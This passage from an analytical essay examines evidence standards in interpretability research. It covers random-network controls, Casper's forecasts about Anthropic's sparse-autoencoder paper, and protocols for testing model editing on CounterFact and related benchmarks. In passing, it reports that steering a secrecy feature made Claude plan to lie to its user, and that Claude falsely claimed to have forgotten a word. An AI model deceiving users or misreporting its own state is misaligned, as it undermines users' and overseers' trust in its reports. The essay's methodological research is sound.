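- **Parts of speech.** Only the middle layers of BERT passed the test, and the trained model's advantage was much smaller than it had looked in comparison with a simple baseline.
- **Locations of places.** Here they probed Pythia-160m, a small language model, for the latitude and longitude of named places. Its last layers passed the test, so this finding held up.

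The result for film reviews does not prove that BERT had learned nothing about sentiment. With 20 random versions, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 4.8%, and it rises to 9.5% if even one random version does as well as the trained model. The trained model must therefore beat all 20 to pass at the usual 5% threshold. Its advantage over the random versions also grew in the later layers, which suggests that it may have learned something that a larger test would detect.

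SAEs have a similar problem. Méloux and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues in which SAEs found apparently interpretable features in language models with random weights. The interpretability of an SAE's features is therefore weak evidence that they reveal what the model learned in training.

These controls detect a different fault from streetlight bias, and Méloux and colleagues call passing such a test "a very low bar". The Golden Gate Bridge feature would presumably pass easily, since a random network cannot produce text about bridges, but the demonstration would still provide little evidence about other edits. The experiments show, however, that researchers can find attractive results where there is nothing to discover.

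### Did anyone search for a task that worked?

Casper inferred possible p-hacking partly from missing details about how researchers had chosen their tasks. A team that tried ten tasks and published the best could leave out those details, but so could a team that tried one task because a colleague suggested it. The omission is therefore weak evidence of p-hacking unless the first kind of team is much more likely to leave the details out.

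There is some evidence that Wang and colleagues did not set out to show only favourable results. They published a test that their circuit failed, which they could easily have left out. A good circuit should keep behaving like the full model when researchers switch off the same parts of both. Theirs did for random choices of parts, but when the team searched for the most damaging choice, they found a gap between the two as large as 87% of the model's original score.

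*Help out Redwood Research's interpretability team* says that acronyms and induction (continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text) also fit Redwood's own criteria better than their task did. However, Redwood published these criteria when the paper on Mary and John was already forthcoming, so they cannot show what the team was looking for at the start.

Casper's critique was itself open to selection effects. He chose which papers to discuss, and he said that each had at least one of four faults: cherry-picked results, toy tasks, methods that depend too heavily on human effort, or a lack of useful applications. Few papers would be likely to avoid all four. In his favour, he discussed some of the most influential papers in the field, where faults matter most, and gave one of his own papers as an example of weak evaluation.

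There is therefore strong evidence that circuit researchers favoured easy tasks, but the claim that they ran many tasks and hid the failures remains a suspicion.

### In defence of easy tasks

Casper thought some research on toy problems was worthwhile. He wrote that the field "absolutely" needs exploratory work, and he thought the papers he criticised had made fairly compelling cases for their explanations. But he objected that such work took up most of the field's effort. He also asked researchers to say when their work was exploratory and to explain how it could lead to something practical.

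Biologists have learned a great deal about other species by starting with a few convenient ones, such as fruit flies and mice. Wang and colleagues used this comparison to defend their choice, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* develops it. If many researchers study the same network, they can check each other's results and share tools. But the survey also warns that researchers who study only toy models may develop methods that fail in the settings that matter for safety.

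The work on Mary and John has since lent some support to the comparison. When Wang and colleagues switched off the heads that normally copy the right name, the model's score fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They had not expected this, and they didn't know whether it happened elsewhere. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues described similar self-repair in language models as the "hydra effect". Other researchers found the Mary and John circuit in the larger GPT-2 medium, which reuses much of it to name the colours of objects. By intervening on the shared parts, they raised the model's accuracy on the colour task from 49.6% to 93.7%.

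Easy tasks can therefore lead to discoveries that apply to other tasks and models, even though they are a poor guide to how often a method will succeed. Similarly, a biologist who learns how genes work in fruit flies may have learned something about people, but would not assume that an experiment will take as long in people as it did in flies.

### A record that would settle the question

To find out whether a team had searched for a favourable task, a reader would need a dated list of every task the team considered. The list should show who suggested each task, what the team already knew about how the tool would do on it, whether anyone tried it, even for a few minutes, and why the team continued with it or stopped.

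Redwood's request for tasks comes closest to such a list among the cases here. It lists about ten candidates, from guessing email addresses to numbering citations, and gives the criteria for judging them. Members of the public suggested more in the comments, such as predicting "or" after "either". But the page does not record which of these tasks the team went on to study, or what it found. Readers should have much less confidence in the method if the team analysed five tasks and found a clear circuit only for the Mary and John task than if it analysed that task alone or succeeded equally on all five.

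Researchers could work through the whole list now and publish every result, including the failures. This would show how often the method succeeds on tasks of this type, but it would not reveal what happened in 2022. It would also leave out tasks without a simple rule, which Redwood's criteria excluded.

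## What did the 2024 forecasts about Anthropic's research show?

On 5 May 2024, Stephen Casper posted ten predictions about Anthropic's next paper on SAEs, each with a probability, and promised to report which ones he got right. He expected some promising demonstrations, but no practical use in which SAEs beat existing tools. By writing down his standards before the paper came out, he avoided the objection that he had chosen them to suit its faults. A sceptic could raise that objection to most of his criticisms, which he made after reading the papers.

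The first three predictions covered things interpretability researchers had done before, such as finding a feature that looked interpretable, and he gave each of them at least 80%. The other seven covered more ambitious experiments, mostly practical uses, and he gave none of them more than 25%.

### What Anthropic published

*Scaling Monosemanticity* appeared 16 days later, on 21 May. Templeton and colleagues wanted to know whether SAEs, which had worked on small language models, would also work on a commercial one. They trained three SAEs of different sizes on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet. In the largest, 65% of the 34 million features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million in use.

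Nobody could read through 12 million features, so the team searched for the ones they wanted. Usually they gave the model a short text about a concept and looked at which features activated most strongly. They often added texts on other subjects and discarded any feature that activated on those too. Sometimes they asked Claude to write the texts, such as ones about AIs pretending to be good.

They then steered the model with the features they had found. At every position in the text, they split the activations into the part the SAE could rebuild and the part it missed. They fixed one feature in the rebuilt part at a new value, added the missing part back unchanged, and let the model continue. They usually tried values up to ten times the feature's natural maximum, since values around a hundred times produced nonsense. At ten times its maximum, the Golden Gate Bridge feature made Claude identify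 itself as the bridge. At five times the maximum, a feature for unsafe code made it write a program with a security flaw, and a feature for secrecy made it plan to lie to the user.

Anthropic also let the public talk for 24 hours to a version of Claude with the bridge feature turned up. According to *Golden Gate Claude*, Anthropic's post announcing the demonstration, this version would recommend spending $10 to drive across the bridge and pay the toll, and its love story was about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic called the intervention "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations, but its effect on behaviour was much less precise. The bridge came up in most replies whether or not it was relevant, which would be a failure for anyone who wanted to change one fact about the bridge.

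The steering experiments were reasonable tests of what the features meant. The team interpreted each feature from the texts that activated it, then turned it up in unrelated texts, which could have shown the interpretation to be wrong. They wrote that they wanted to confirm the features' effects, not to improve steering for its own sake. But the experiments are weak evidence about SAEs as a steering tool, because the team did not report how often steering failed.

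Their comparison with another steering method had a more serious problem. They took seven examples in which steering with an SAE feature had already worked. For each one, they used the other method to build a steering direction from one or two texts about the concept and one or two that were not. This direction worked about as well in two cases and failed in five. Because the SAE had already succeeded in all seven, the other method could at best match it. A researcher who started with seven successes for the other method could have made the SAE look worse in the same way. Templeton and colleagues described the comparison as qualitative and said that other methods might do as well or better with more examples.

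One test in the paper resembled a list fixed in advance, although it measured what the dictionary contained, not what the team could do with it. Claude could name every London borough, but the team found features for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. They also checked chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category, and found that the dictionary often lacked features for concepts that were rare in the training data. They estimated that capturing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with about a billion active features. A missing feature does not make an edit impossible, because several related features together may pick out the concept. Still, the 60% figure is more informative than the bridge example, because the team did not choose the boroughs for having features.

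### The score

Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced Casper's ten predictions in *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper* (2024). The table paraphrases them and adds Casper's verdicts on the paper.

| | Prediction | Probability | Done? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People look at the texts that activate features and judge whether they make sense | 99% | Yes | +0.01 |
| 2 | The team picks features that look interpretable and turns them up or down | 95% | Yes | +0.05 |
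| 3 | The team gives a cherry-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes | +0.20 |
| 4 | Fine-tuning a model through its SAE beats standard low-cost fine-tuning | 20% | No | −0.20 |
| 5 | Running a model through an SAE removes abilities that the SAE's training data did not cover | 20% | No | −0.20 |
| 6 | The team finds and fixes a harmful behaviour that the SAE's training data did cover | 25% | No | −0.25 |
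| 7 | The team finds and fixes a new fault that the SAE's training data did not cover | 5% | No | −0.05 |
| 8 | The SAE detects unusual inputs because it rebuilds their activations badly | 15% | No | −0.15 |
| 9 | The team trains a model to withstand harmful changes to its SAE features | 10% | No | −0.10 |
| 10 | The team makes arbitrary edits that it did not choose by looking at features | 5% | No | −0.05 |
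| | **Total** | **3.74 expected** | **3 done** | **−0.74** |

The paper did the three things to which Casper had given a probability above 50%, and none of the other seven. He also scored the paper, adding 1 − *p* points for each thing it did and subtracting *p* points for each thing it did not do, where *p* was the probability he had given. The paper gained 0.26 points for the three and lost 1.00 for the seven, for a total of −0.74. Casper concluded that it had underperformed his expectations.

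The formula simplifies. Each prediction contributes 1 − *p* or 0 − *p*, so the total is the number of things done minus the sum of the probabilities:

*score = 3 − 3.74 = −0.74*

The score therefore compares the paper with one critic's expectations. If Casper had given every prediction 30%, he would have expected three achievements, and the same paper would have scored zero. The score also ignores which items the team achieved. A paper that skipped the first three items and did three of the difficult ones would also have scored −0.74, although Casper would surely have preferred it.

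The Brier score measures a forecaster's accuracy by averaging the squared gaps between each probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Casper scored 0.022, which is very good, although two of his ten predictions were close to certain.

A score of −0.74 is also only mildly disappointing. If Casper's probabilities were right and the items were independent, the score would average zero with a standard deviation of about 1.0. On the same assumptions, the paper had a one-in-three chance of doing none of the last seven things.

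Casper was both forecaster and judge, and one of his verdicts decided whether the score was negative. In one experiment, the team asked Claude to forget a word. Claude said it had, which is impossible for a model of this kind. When the team turned up a feature for internal conflict, Claude revealed the word and said it could not forget it. Casper counted the paper's safety experiments towards item 3 but not item 6, because the team had not shown that its method was competitive with others. This seems fair, since few people would call the false claim harmful. If he had counted the experiments towards item 6, the paper would have scored +0.26.

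### The tenth prediction

The last item is the most relevant to streetlight bias. Casper gave only a 5% chance to experiments on behaviours "that weren't cherry-picked based on analysis of SAE neurons". He suggested that Anthropic could take a random sample of the edits in the paper on MEMIT, a method for changing many of a model's stored facts at once, and try to make them with an SAE. The team would then have to look for a feature to make a given edit, instead of choosing an edit to suit a feature they had already found. Random sampling would also prevent them from picking only the easy edits.

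Casper did not expect Anthropic to try this or to succeed at it. Yet in both Mowshowitz's copy and the copy on a prediction market, the sentence ends with Casper feeling "confident that SAE's would be competitive" with other editing methods. "Would" is almost certainly a slip for "wouldn't", because it contradicts the clause just before it and Casper wrote later that year that he was not sure competitive arbitrary edits were possible. Both copies have the same wording, so we can't tell from them whether he made the slip himself.

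Casper's 5% forecast was mainly about what Anthropic would attempt. The paper did not include the experiment, so Casper was right about the team's choice, but the outcome did not show whether an SAE could make the edits.

Casper later developed the same idea by calling for a predetermined set of edits. He suggested using a set from the MEMIT researchers and asked for comparisons with other ways of changing a model.

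A test needs both a task list fixed in advance and a baseline. The list alone does not show whether fine-tuning would have done better, and a baseline can mislead without a fixed list, as it did in the comparison on seven examples that the SAE had already passed.

### The replies

Several readers thought Casper had judged the paper by the wrong question. One commenter pointed out that nobody had known how SAEs would behave on a large model. They might have worked worse because they were harder to train, or better because a larger model has more room to keep its concepts apart. Another added that independent researchers could run many of Casper's experiments but not the scaling experiment. This is a good defence of the paper, and Casper himself called its experiments brilliant, but the steering examples still aren't evidence that SAEs are a competitive way to edit a model.

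Another commenter, who considered the steering examples a practical task, suggested that steering could improve on the usual way of correcting a model's behaviour, which is to train it on human ratings of its answers. Steering with features that an SAE found by itself might avoid some of the ways this training goes wrong. John Pressman, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argued that a researcher who builds a steering direction from examples imposes a concept on the model, whereas an SAE may reveal which concepts the model already uses. Both arguments are plausible, but the advantages they describe still need to be tested.

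Neel Nanda thought the two sides were partly talking past each other. In his view, Anthropic's team wanted to understand SAEs and show that they scaled, while much of the excitement came from people who had never heard of steering. Mowshowitz agreed and thought Casper's standard was unreasonable for a single paper. He expected other researchers to accomplish most of what was missing within a year.

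Mowshowitz was less sure about how the paper's examples were selected. He noticed that three of the first four features in the paper concerned physical objects, and that its long list of limitations did not cover how typical the demonstrations were. One of the paper's authors assured him that they had not cherry-picked, and Mowshowitz took Anthropic's publication of 3,000 randomly chosen features as evidence that the findings were robust. However, the random features do not show how often steering works. Templeton and colleagues also describe at least one result, their account of how Claude works out the capital of Kobe Bryant's state, as "somewhat cherry-picked".

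The remaining dispute was about publicity. Casper worried that "safety washing" explained Anthropic's interpretability research better than practical safety work did. He also connected the research's publicity to the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz telling Britain's House of Lords that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI models being black boxes. Commenters replied that the firm was to blame for that claim. Chris Olah had told *The New York Times* that many challenges remained, and the paper states that it "does not show that any features are actually useful for safety".

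Casper accepted that this was basically fair, but he thought the misunderstanding came partly from unqualified claims such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models", which Templeton and colleagues list as a key result. That sentence is true of many features in the paper, but a reader could easily take it to mean that SAEs make large models interpretable. The forecasts cannot show what motivated the team, because researchers who only wanted to know whether SAEs scaled would have run much the same experiments.

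### The second list and "the next paper"

In October 2024 Casper published eight new predictions, this time about the next SAE paper from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. He now required the method to compete with suitable baselines in every case:

- **60%:** finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that the SAE's training data covered.
- **20% each:** finding new inputs that make the model misbehave, and detecting anomalies.
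- **15% each:** fixing a harmful behaviour that the training data clearly did not cover, fine-tuning the model through its SAE, and making arbitrary edits.
- **10% each:** attacking the model through its SAE features or training it to resist such attacks, and making it robust to harmful behaviours that the training data did not cover.

Casper had tripled his probability for arbitrary edits, even though the new version also required the edits to work well. They were the only item on the list that he doubted was possible.

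Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected to the phrase "the next paper". He said that if his colleagues got a good result on any one item, they would probably publish it on its own. They might also publish a negative result, a study of how SAEs work, or a use not on the list. The outcome would therefore depend on what a team considered "a publishable unit of work". Shah thought the probabilities should add up to well under 100%, and he recommended asking what would happen by a fixed date.

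Casper replied that his probabilities added up to 165%, so he expected the next paper to do 1.65 of the eight things on average, which did not seem crazy to him. But he conceded that Shah had a point and promised not to complain too much if the paper did one thing really well. Another commenter suggested that Casper had meant the next major paper, which would probably contain more than one result.

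Casper's scoring rule makes Shah's objection stronger. Under the October list, a paper that did one thing superbly would score 1 − 1.65, or −0.65, almost as bad as the score for *Scaling Monosemanticity*. If a company published two good results in one paper, it would score +0.35, but if the company published them separately, the first paper would score −0.65. Scoring everything published before a deadline together would solve this problem.

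### What the markets measured

Two public forecasting questions did use deadlines. One, Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, was about whether researchers would publicly achieve eight of the original ten items by 26 May 2025, on a model roughly as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. The first three had already happened, so a Yes required at least five of the other seven. At one point during trading, the market probability was 16%. After the deadline, the market's creator presumed that the threshold had not been met and invited anyone to argue otherwise. The market resolved No on 2 June.

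This is weak evidence against Mowshowitz's expectation that most of the missing items would arrive within a year. The market would have resolved No even if researchers had achieved four of the seven items. It also had only 18 traders, and its page does not record a verdict on each item.

Nanda posted a question on Metaculus, a forecasting site, about whether anyone would within a year use SAEs or a similar method to beat the baselines on a downstream task. This was a much lower bar, and forecasters gave it a 63% chance of being met when Casper wrote about it in October 2024. Casper thought the figure was too low, despite his doubts about Anthropic's papers. His views were consistent, because a single paper from one company is far less likely to contain a practical success than a year of work by the whole field.

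As Casper described the question, one success would be enough for a Yes, so the forecast was about the field's best result rather than its typical one. Twenty independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of beating the baselines, would produce at least one success 64% of the time. A forecaster could therefore agree with the 63% forecast and still expect SAEs to fail nineteen times out of twenty. Later work from Nanda's research group points towards a mixed record. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Subhash and Josh report that SAE probes did not consistently beat baselines under difficult conditions.

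### Forecasts and commitments

Casper's forecast did constrain his own criticism. He had asked for arbitrary edits before the paper came out, so nobody could accuse him of inventing the test after seeing that Anthropic had left it out. Critics rarely give this kind of evidence of their own consistency, and he needed only a few paragraphs to provide it.

But the forecast did not oblige Anthropic to run any of the tests. The team had not agreed to the list, and with 16 days left it had probably finished most of its experiments. Casper's record improved when the team ignored a test that he thought it would ignore. He would have been right about item 10 whether SAEs were excellent at arbitrary edits or useless at them.

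Anthropic could instead have announced, before searching the dictionary, that it would draw 100 edits at random from the MEMIT paper, attempt all of them with both the SAE and fine-tuning, and publish both success rates. The team could not then have replaced a difficult edit with the Golden Gate Bridge, and a poor result would have counted against the method.

Nanda's question came closer to this than Casper's lists did, because Nanda worked on SAEs himself and set a pass mark in advance. Casper also inferred that Nanda and his colleagues were already trying to meet it. But they could still choose any downstream task, including one they had picked after seeing where SAEs did well.

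## How would a tool be tested on edits fixed in advance?

Casper's test needs a list of edits that nobody wrote with SAEs in mind. Researchers who study how to change the facts a language model has learned already use such lists. The best known is CounterFact, which includes edits such as changing the location of Gazi University's headquarters from Ankara to Glasgow.

### ROME and its two lists

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced both CounterFact and an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for where the language model GPT-2 XL stores a fact, such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. They added random noise to the model's internal representation of the words "Space Needle", which usually kept it from giving the right answer. Then they restored the original activations one at a time to see which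 ones brought the answer back. Some of the important activations were just before the output, as they had expected. The others were in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name.

ROME treats the weights *W* of one such layer as a lookup table, in which a key that represents the subject retrieves a value that represents what the model knows about it. To make an edit, ROME computes the subject's key *k*, searches for a value *v* that makes the model give the new answer, and writes the pair into the table:

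*W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ*

Here *C* summarises the keys that the layer normally receives, and *Λ* is proportional to the gap between *v* and the value the layer currently returns for *k*. The edit makes *k* retrieve *v* while changing the rest of the table as little as possible. Each edit takes about two seconds.

The team first tried 10,000 edits from zsRE, an older set of questions with true answers. One record contains the year the Panzer 58 tank entered service, a reworded question about that year, and an unrelated question about an Australian strike to check for damage. ROME succeeded on 99.8% of the edits, but ordinary fine-tuning nearly matched it at 99.6%. The check for damage was almost useless because an edit about a tank is unlikely to affect a question about a strike. The model answered 24.2% of the unrelated questions correctly before any edit, and between 23.2% and 24.9% afterwards,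 depending on the method.

CounterFact is harder. Its 21,919 records ask for false facts, most of which the model considers unlikely at first, and they check for damage to closely related facts. The team took the true facts from an existing database and drew each false answer from the answers to other questions of the same kind. This is the full record for Gazi University:

| Part of the record | Content |
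|---|---|
| Requested edit | "The headquarters of Gazi University is in": change Ankara to Glasgow |
| Two paraphrases | "The headquarter of Gazi University is located in"; "Gazi University is headquartered in" |
| Ten neighbouring prompts, which should still give Ankara | The headquarters of TRT Haber, TRT Avaz, AnadoluJet, Agricultural Bank (in two wordings), the National Intelligence Organization, the Turkish Red Crescent, the Turkish Historical Society, and the sports clubs MKE Ankaragücü and Gençlerbirliği |
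| Ten openings for free text | What surrounds the headquarters (three times), which restaurants surround it (four times), and how to get there (three times) |
| Reference texts | Wikipedia articles about organisations that really have their headquarters in Glasgow |

The main measures compare the probabilities that the edited model gives to the new answer and the true one:

- Efficacy (*E*) is the share of records in which the new answer is more likely than the true one on the original prompt.
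- The paraphrase score (*P*) is the same share on the reworded prompts.
- The neighbourhood score (*N*) is the share of neighbouring prompts on which the true answer is still more likely than the new one.

The overall score is their harmonic mean:

*S = 3 / (1/E + 1/P + 1/N)*

Because the overall score is a harmonic mean, a method cannot score high by doing well on two measures and badly on the third. MEND, a rival method that trains a second network to make the edits, scored 100%, 97.0% and 5.5% on GPT-2 XL after the team trained it on CounterFact. It made the requested edits but spoiled nearly all the neighbouring facts. Its plain average would be 67.5, but its harmonic mean is 14.9. ROME scored 100%, 96.4% and 75.4%, or 89.2 overall. Other measures check whether the free text is repetitive and whether it resembles the reference texts.

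Efficacy is a lenient measure because a model passes if it assigns Glasgow a higher probability than Ankara, even if Istanbul is more probable than both. GPT-2 XL passed on 22.2% of the records before it was edited.

ROME makes one edit at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which extends ROME to thousands of simultaneous edits and spreads the changes across several layers. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to the model GPT-J, MEMIT scored 85.8 overall. ROME, which had to make the edits one after another, fell to 50.3.

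The MEMIT paper reports results for 27 kinds of fact. Every method it tested had trouble changing the sport an athlete plays, so a team could raise its score by leaving athletes out.

### A plan for testing an SAE

To make the model place Gazi University in Glasgow, a team with an SAE would look for a feature that responds to Glasgow and turn it up, perhaps while turning down one for Ankara. If the team did this in every text, as Anthropic did with the Golden Gate Bridge, the model would probably place the Turkish Red Crescent in Glasgow too. To avoid this, the team would need features specific to the university, or a rule that steers the model only when the university's name appears.

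Before looking for any of these features, the team could write down a plan:

1. Name the exact model and SAE, and do not change them.
2. Discard the records on which the unedited model already prefers the false answer, since a tool could pass these by doing nothing.
3. Draw 200 of the remaining records using a public random seed, such as the winning numbers of a lottery that takes place after the team publishes the plan. Draw another 50 for practice, and tune every method on those alone.
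4. Allow every method the same effort per edit, such as 20 trial settings and ten minutes of computing. A method may use the original prompt to choose its settings, but not the paraphrases or the neighbouring prompts.
5. Run three baselines: a prompt that states the new fact, fine-tuning, and ROME. If the tool makes all 200 edits at once, use MEMIT instead of ROME.
6. Count an edit as a success if the model, writing freely, gives the new answer to both paraphrases and gets at most one more neighbouring prompt wrong than it did before.
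7. Count an edit as a failure if the tool cannot attempt it.
8. Set the pass mark. For example, the SAE must succeed on at least 70% of the edits and do significantly better than every baseline.
9. Publish the result of each of the 200 edits.

Rule 7 can greatly change the result. Suppose the SAE has no suitable feature for 60 of the 200 edits, and the team succeeds on 119 of the other 140. The team could report a success rate of 85% on the edits it attempted, but someone with a new edit of this kind should expect success only about 60% of the time. Missing features are likely, since even Anthropic's largest SAE lacked features for many London boroughs.

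The baselines need the same advantages as the SAE. If the team steers only when a text mentions Gazi University, the prompting baseline should also add its sentence about Glasgow only for those texts. Otherwise the SAE could score better on neighbouring facts because of the name check rather than its features.

The 70% pass mark is arbitrary, and some teams will have good reasons to choose another. An SAE that only matches fine-tuning might still be useful if its edits are easier to undo. A team that expects this can say so in the plan and state how far behind fine-tuning the SAE may fall. The team should not wait until the SAE has lost the comparison to make this argument.

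### What 200 edits can show

If the SAE succeeds on 160 of the 200 edits, its success rate is 80%, with a standard error of

*√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.028*

or 2.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 74.5% to 85.5%. This describes how the SAE would do on all the eligible records in CounterFact. It says less about other kinds of fact, because CounterFact covers only about 34 relations, such as the location of a headquarters or the sport an athlete plays.

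Since every method attempts the same 200 edits, the team can compare them edit by edit. Suppose the results for the SAE and fine-tuning are:

| | Fine-tuning succeeds | Fine-tuning fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE succeeds | 130 | 30 | 160 |
| SAE fails | 14 | 26 | 40 |
| Total | 144 | 56 | 200 |

The SAE leads by 80% to 72%. Both methods succeed or both fail on 156 edits, so the comparison depends on the other 44, which favour the SAE 30 to 14. If the methods were equally good, each of these 44 edits would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 2.3% of the time. The SAE's lead is therefore significant at the usual 5% level.

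An analyst who ignored the pairing would miss this. Treating the two success rates as separate samples gives a standard error of 4.3 points for the 8-point difference, and a p-value of about 6%. Pairing removes the variation that arises because some edits are hard for both methods.

Even so, 200 edits may be too few. If the SAE's true advantage were 8 points and the methods disagreed as often as in the table, the result would be significant only about two times in three. With 400 edits, it would be significant about nine times in ten. The team should make this calculation before drawing the edits, because adding edits until the result becomes significant would restore the freedom the plan was meant to remove.

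### The nearest experiments

No published study appears to have run Casper's exact test, which uses an SAE to attempt a random sample of MEMIT's edits. In the closest experiments, researchers either used a different kind of edit or chose edits that suited SAEs.

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, used an existing benchmark called RAVEL, which tests whether a tool can change one fact about something without changing a related one. For example, they replaced the values of the features that seemed to encode Toronto's country with the values those features have for Tokyo. The model should then place Toronto in Japan but still in North America. They tested four public sparse autoencoders and trained a program to choose the best features for each, so that a poor result would not simply reflect a poor choice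 of features.

The score is the average of the accuracy on the fact that should change and the accuracy on the fact that should not. For attempts to change the country in an early layer, the model's ordinary neurons scored 71%, the best SAE, from OpenAI, scored 73%, and the other three SAEs scored between 43% and 59%. In a later layer, all four SAEs scored below the neurons. A method called distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns directions specifically for this task, scored 94% in both layers. The model therefore stores the two facts in a way that a tool can separate, but the SAEs' features mostly did not separate them.

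This is good evidence against those four SAEs, because Chaudhary and Geiger made several choices that favoured them, such as dropping cities whose names take more than one token. But those choices limited the test to 40 cities and one small, old model. The training and test examples also used the same cities, so the experiment does not show how the chosen features would work on new cities.

In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) compared how well SAEs, probes, steering vectors and two "lens" methods could make models mention ten topics, including coffee, yoga and San Francisco, in responses to 210 open-ended prompts. The lens methods translate activations directly into words from the model's vocabulary. The researchers tested every method on the same topics, but they chose those topics partly because the SAEs had features for them.

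The choice of topics should have helped the SAEs, yet the lens methods generally did better. They succeeded about 50% to 60% of the time while keeping the text nearly as coherent as usual. Asking the model to talk about the topic worked better than any of the interpretability methods. Bhalla and colleagues blame the SAEs' results mainly on inaccurate labels. A feature labelled "references to coffee", for instance, sometimes responded to beans. The SAEs' poor results are more convincing than good ones would have been, because the topics favoured them. However, the task resembles the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration and does not test whether a tool can change one fact without changing related ones.

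In May 2026, Lei, Ciobanu and colleagues, in *Interpretability-Guided Layer Selection over Subspace Projection*, tested SAEs as a guide to editing. They fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model, on number theory problems and recorded how its weights changed. They then tried to apply only the useful part of this change to the original model, which solved 29.6% of the number theory problems in a test set:

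- When they kept only the part of the change that lay along relevant SAE features, they lost about 97% of it. Accuracy rose to 33.9%, which was not a significant improvement.
- When they used the SAEs only to choose 14 of the model's 34 layers, and applied the whole change there, accuracy rose to 39.4%.
- When they applied the whole change to every layer, accuracy was 30.0%.

Lei and colleagues conclude that SAEs are better for diagnosing where to edit than for making the edit. The number theory results alone don't quite establish this, because the gap between 33.9% and 39.4% is only about 1.9 standard errors, treating the two runs as independent. But choosing layers also did better on the other six subjects they tested. A bigger concern is that they tried more than 30 configurations. The improvement in number theory over the original model (p = 0.0007) would remain significant after correcting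 for 30 attempts, but the one in geometry (p = 0.029) would not. The study also tests a general ability, so it doesn't show whether an SAE could make a specific edit, such as the one about Gazi University.

### What high scores on these lists missed

A list that outsiders wrote for one purpose can still mislead when used for another. A less obvious problem with CounterFact is that the people who built it had their own method, ROME, to promote. ROME roughly matched fine-tuning on zsRE, but on CounterFact it scored 89.2 on GPT-2 XL, while its best rival scored 66.9.

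Meng and colleagues had good reasons to build a new list, since zsRE could hardly detect damage, and they did not pick the individual facts by hand. But researchers who design a test are likely to test for faults that their own method avoids. CounterFact checks whether an edit that moves Gazi University also moves other organisations in Ankara, but not whether it changes other facts about Gazi University. When *Relation Also Knows* (2024) added this check, ROME and a similar method clearly failed it. The paper also introduced its own editing method, which beat them by more than 30% on the new measure, so once again a method did best on a test that its authors had designed.

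Another weakness is that an edit can succeed without affecting anything that follows from it. If Rome were in France, the Colosseum would be too. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark called RippleEdits to test such consequences. It has 2,000 edits based on recent facts, 1,000 on random facts and 1,000 on popular subjects, with roughly 19 to 27 test questions for each edit. The questions cover six things:

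- facts that follow logically from the edit, such as a new sibling's mother
- facts about the new answer, such as the new sibling's profession
- facts about something connected to the subject, such as the siblings of a company's founder
- the same fact under another name for the subject
- other correct answers that should remain, such as existing siblings
- unrelated facts about the subject

Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked and questions that the model could answer beforehand. The editing methods ROME, MEMIT and MEND still averaged 38% to 66% across the models. They did well when the question used another name for the subject but often did badly on questions about the edit's logical consequences. On GPT-J, ROME got 53.8% of the logical questions right for random facts and 5.5% for popular subjects, which have many more connected facts to update.

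The best method was a prompt that began "Imagine that" and stated the new fact. It beat ROME by 29 points on LLaMA. The original CounterFact comparison did not include a prompt baseline, though one is easy to run.

Counting only successful edits can also distort comparisons between methods. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a run of RippleEdits in which between 18 and 99 of 100 edits counted as successful, depending on the model and method. The average for a method with 18 successes may describe only the easiest edits, so it is not comparable with the average for one with 99. Rule 7 in the plan above avoids this by keeping all 200 edits in the count.

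*MQuAKE* (2023) tests whether a model can use an edited fact as one step in a longer chain. If the edit moves Gazi University's headquarters to Glasgow, a question might ask for the currency of the country where the university is based. According to *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025), one part of the benchmark has 1,000 cases each with two, three and four steps, and another has 1,868 cases based on facts that really changed. On those real changes, every method except fine-tuning made the edits almost perfectly in GPT-J, but the model then answered multi-step questions much worse than before. Asking it to write out its reasoning helped a great deal. Performance fell further as more facts were edited at once.

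A model that gets a question about currency wrong may have failed either to recall the move to Glasgow or to connect Glasgow with the pound. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) separates these cases by including a separate question about each step.

Some people who edit a model may not want every consequence of an edit to follow. A novelist who moves a Turkish university to Scotland might not want the model to change the university's language or history. RippleEdits and MQuAKE are therefore better tests of whether a model applies a correction to related facts than of whether a tool can make a narrow change. A team should decide which of these it wants to test before running either benchmark.

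### The same edits with a more realistic test

Reported success fell most when researchers changed how they scored the edits. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six editing methods on three models, using zsRE, CounterFact and QAEdit, a new list of 19,249 questions from popular question-answering datasets. For QAEdit, they tried to correct each model only on the questions it had answered wrongly.

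They scored every edit in two ways. The usual test in earlier papers helps the model a great deal. If the right answer is Horacio Coppola, the test supplies "Horacio" before the model predicts the next word, even if the model would have written something else. It also stops the model once it has produced as many tokens as the right answer contains. In the realistic test, the model writes its answer and ends it without help, and another model judges whether the answer is right.

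| List of edits | Average success, usual test | Average success, realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 95.6% | 43.8% |
| CounterFact | 96.5% | 55.7% |
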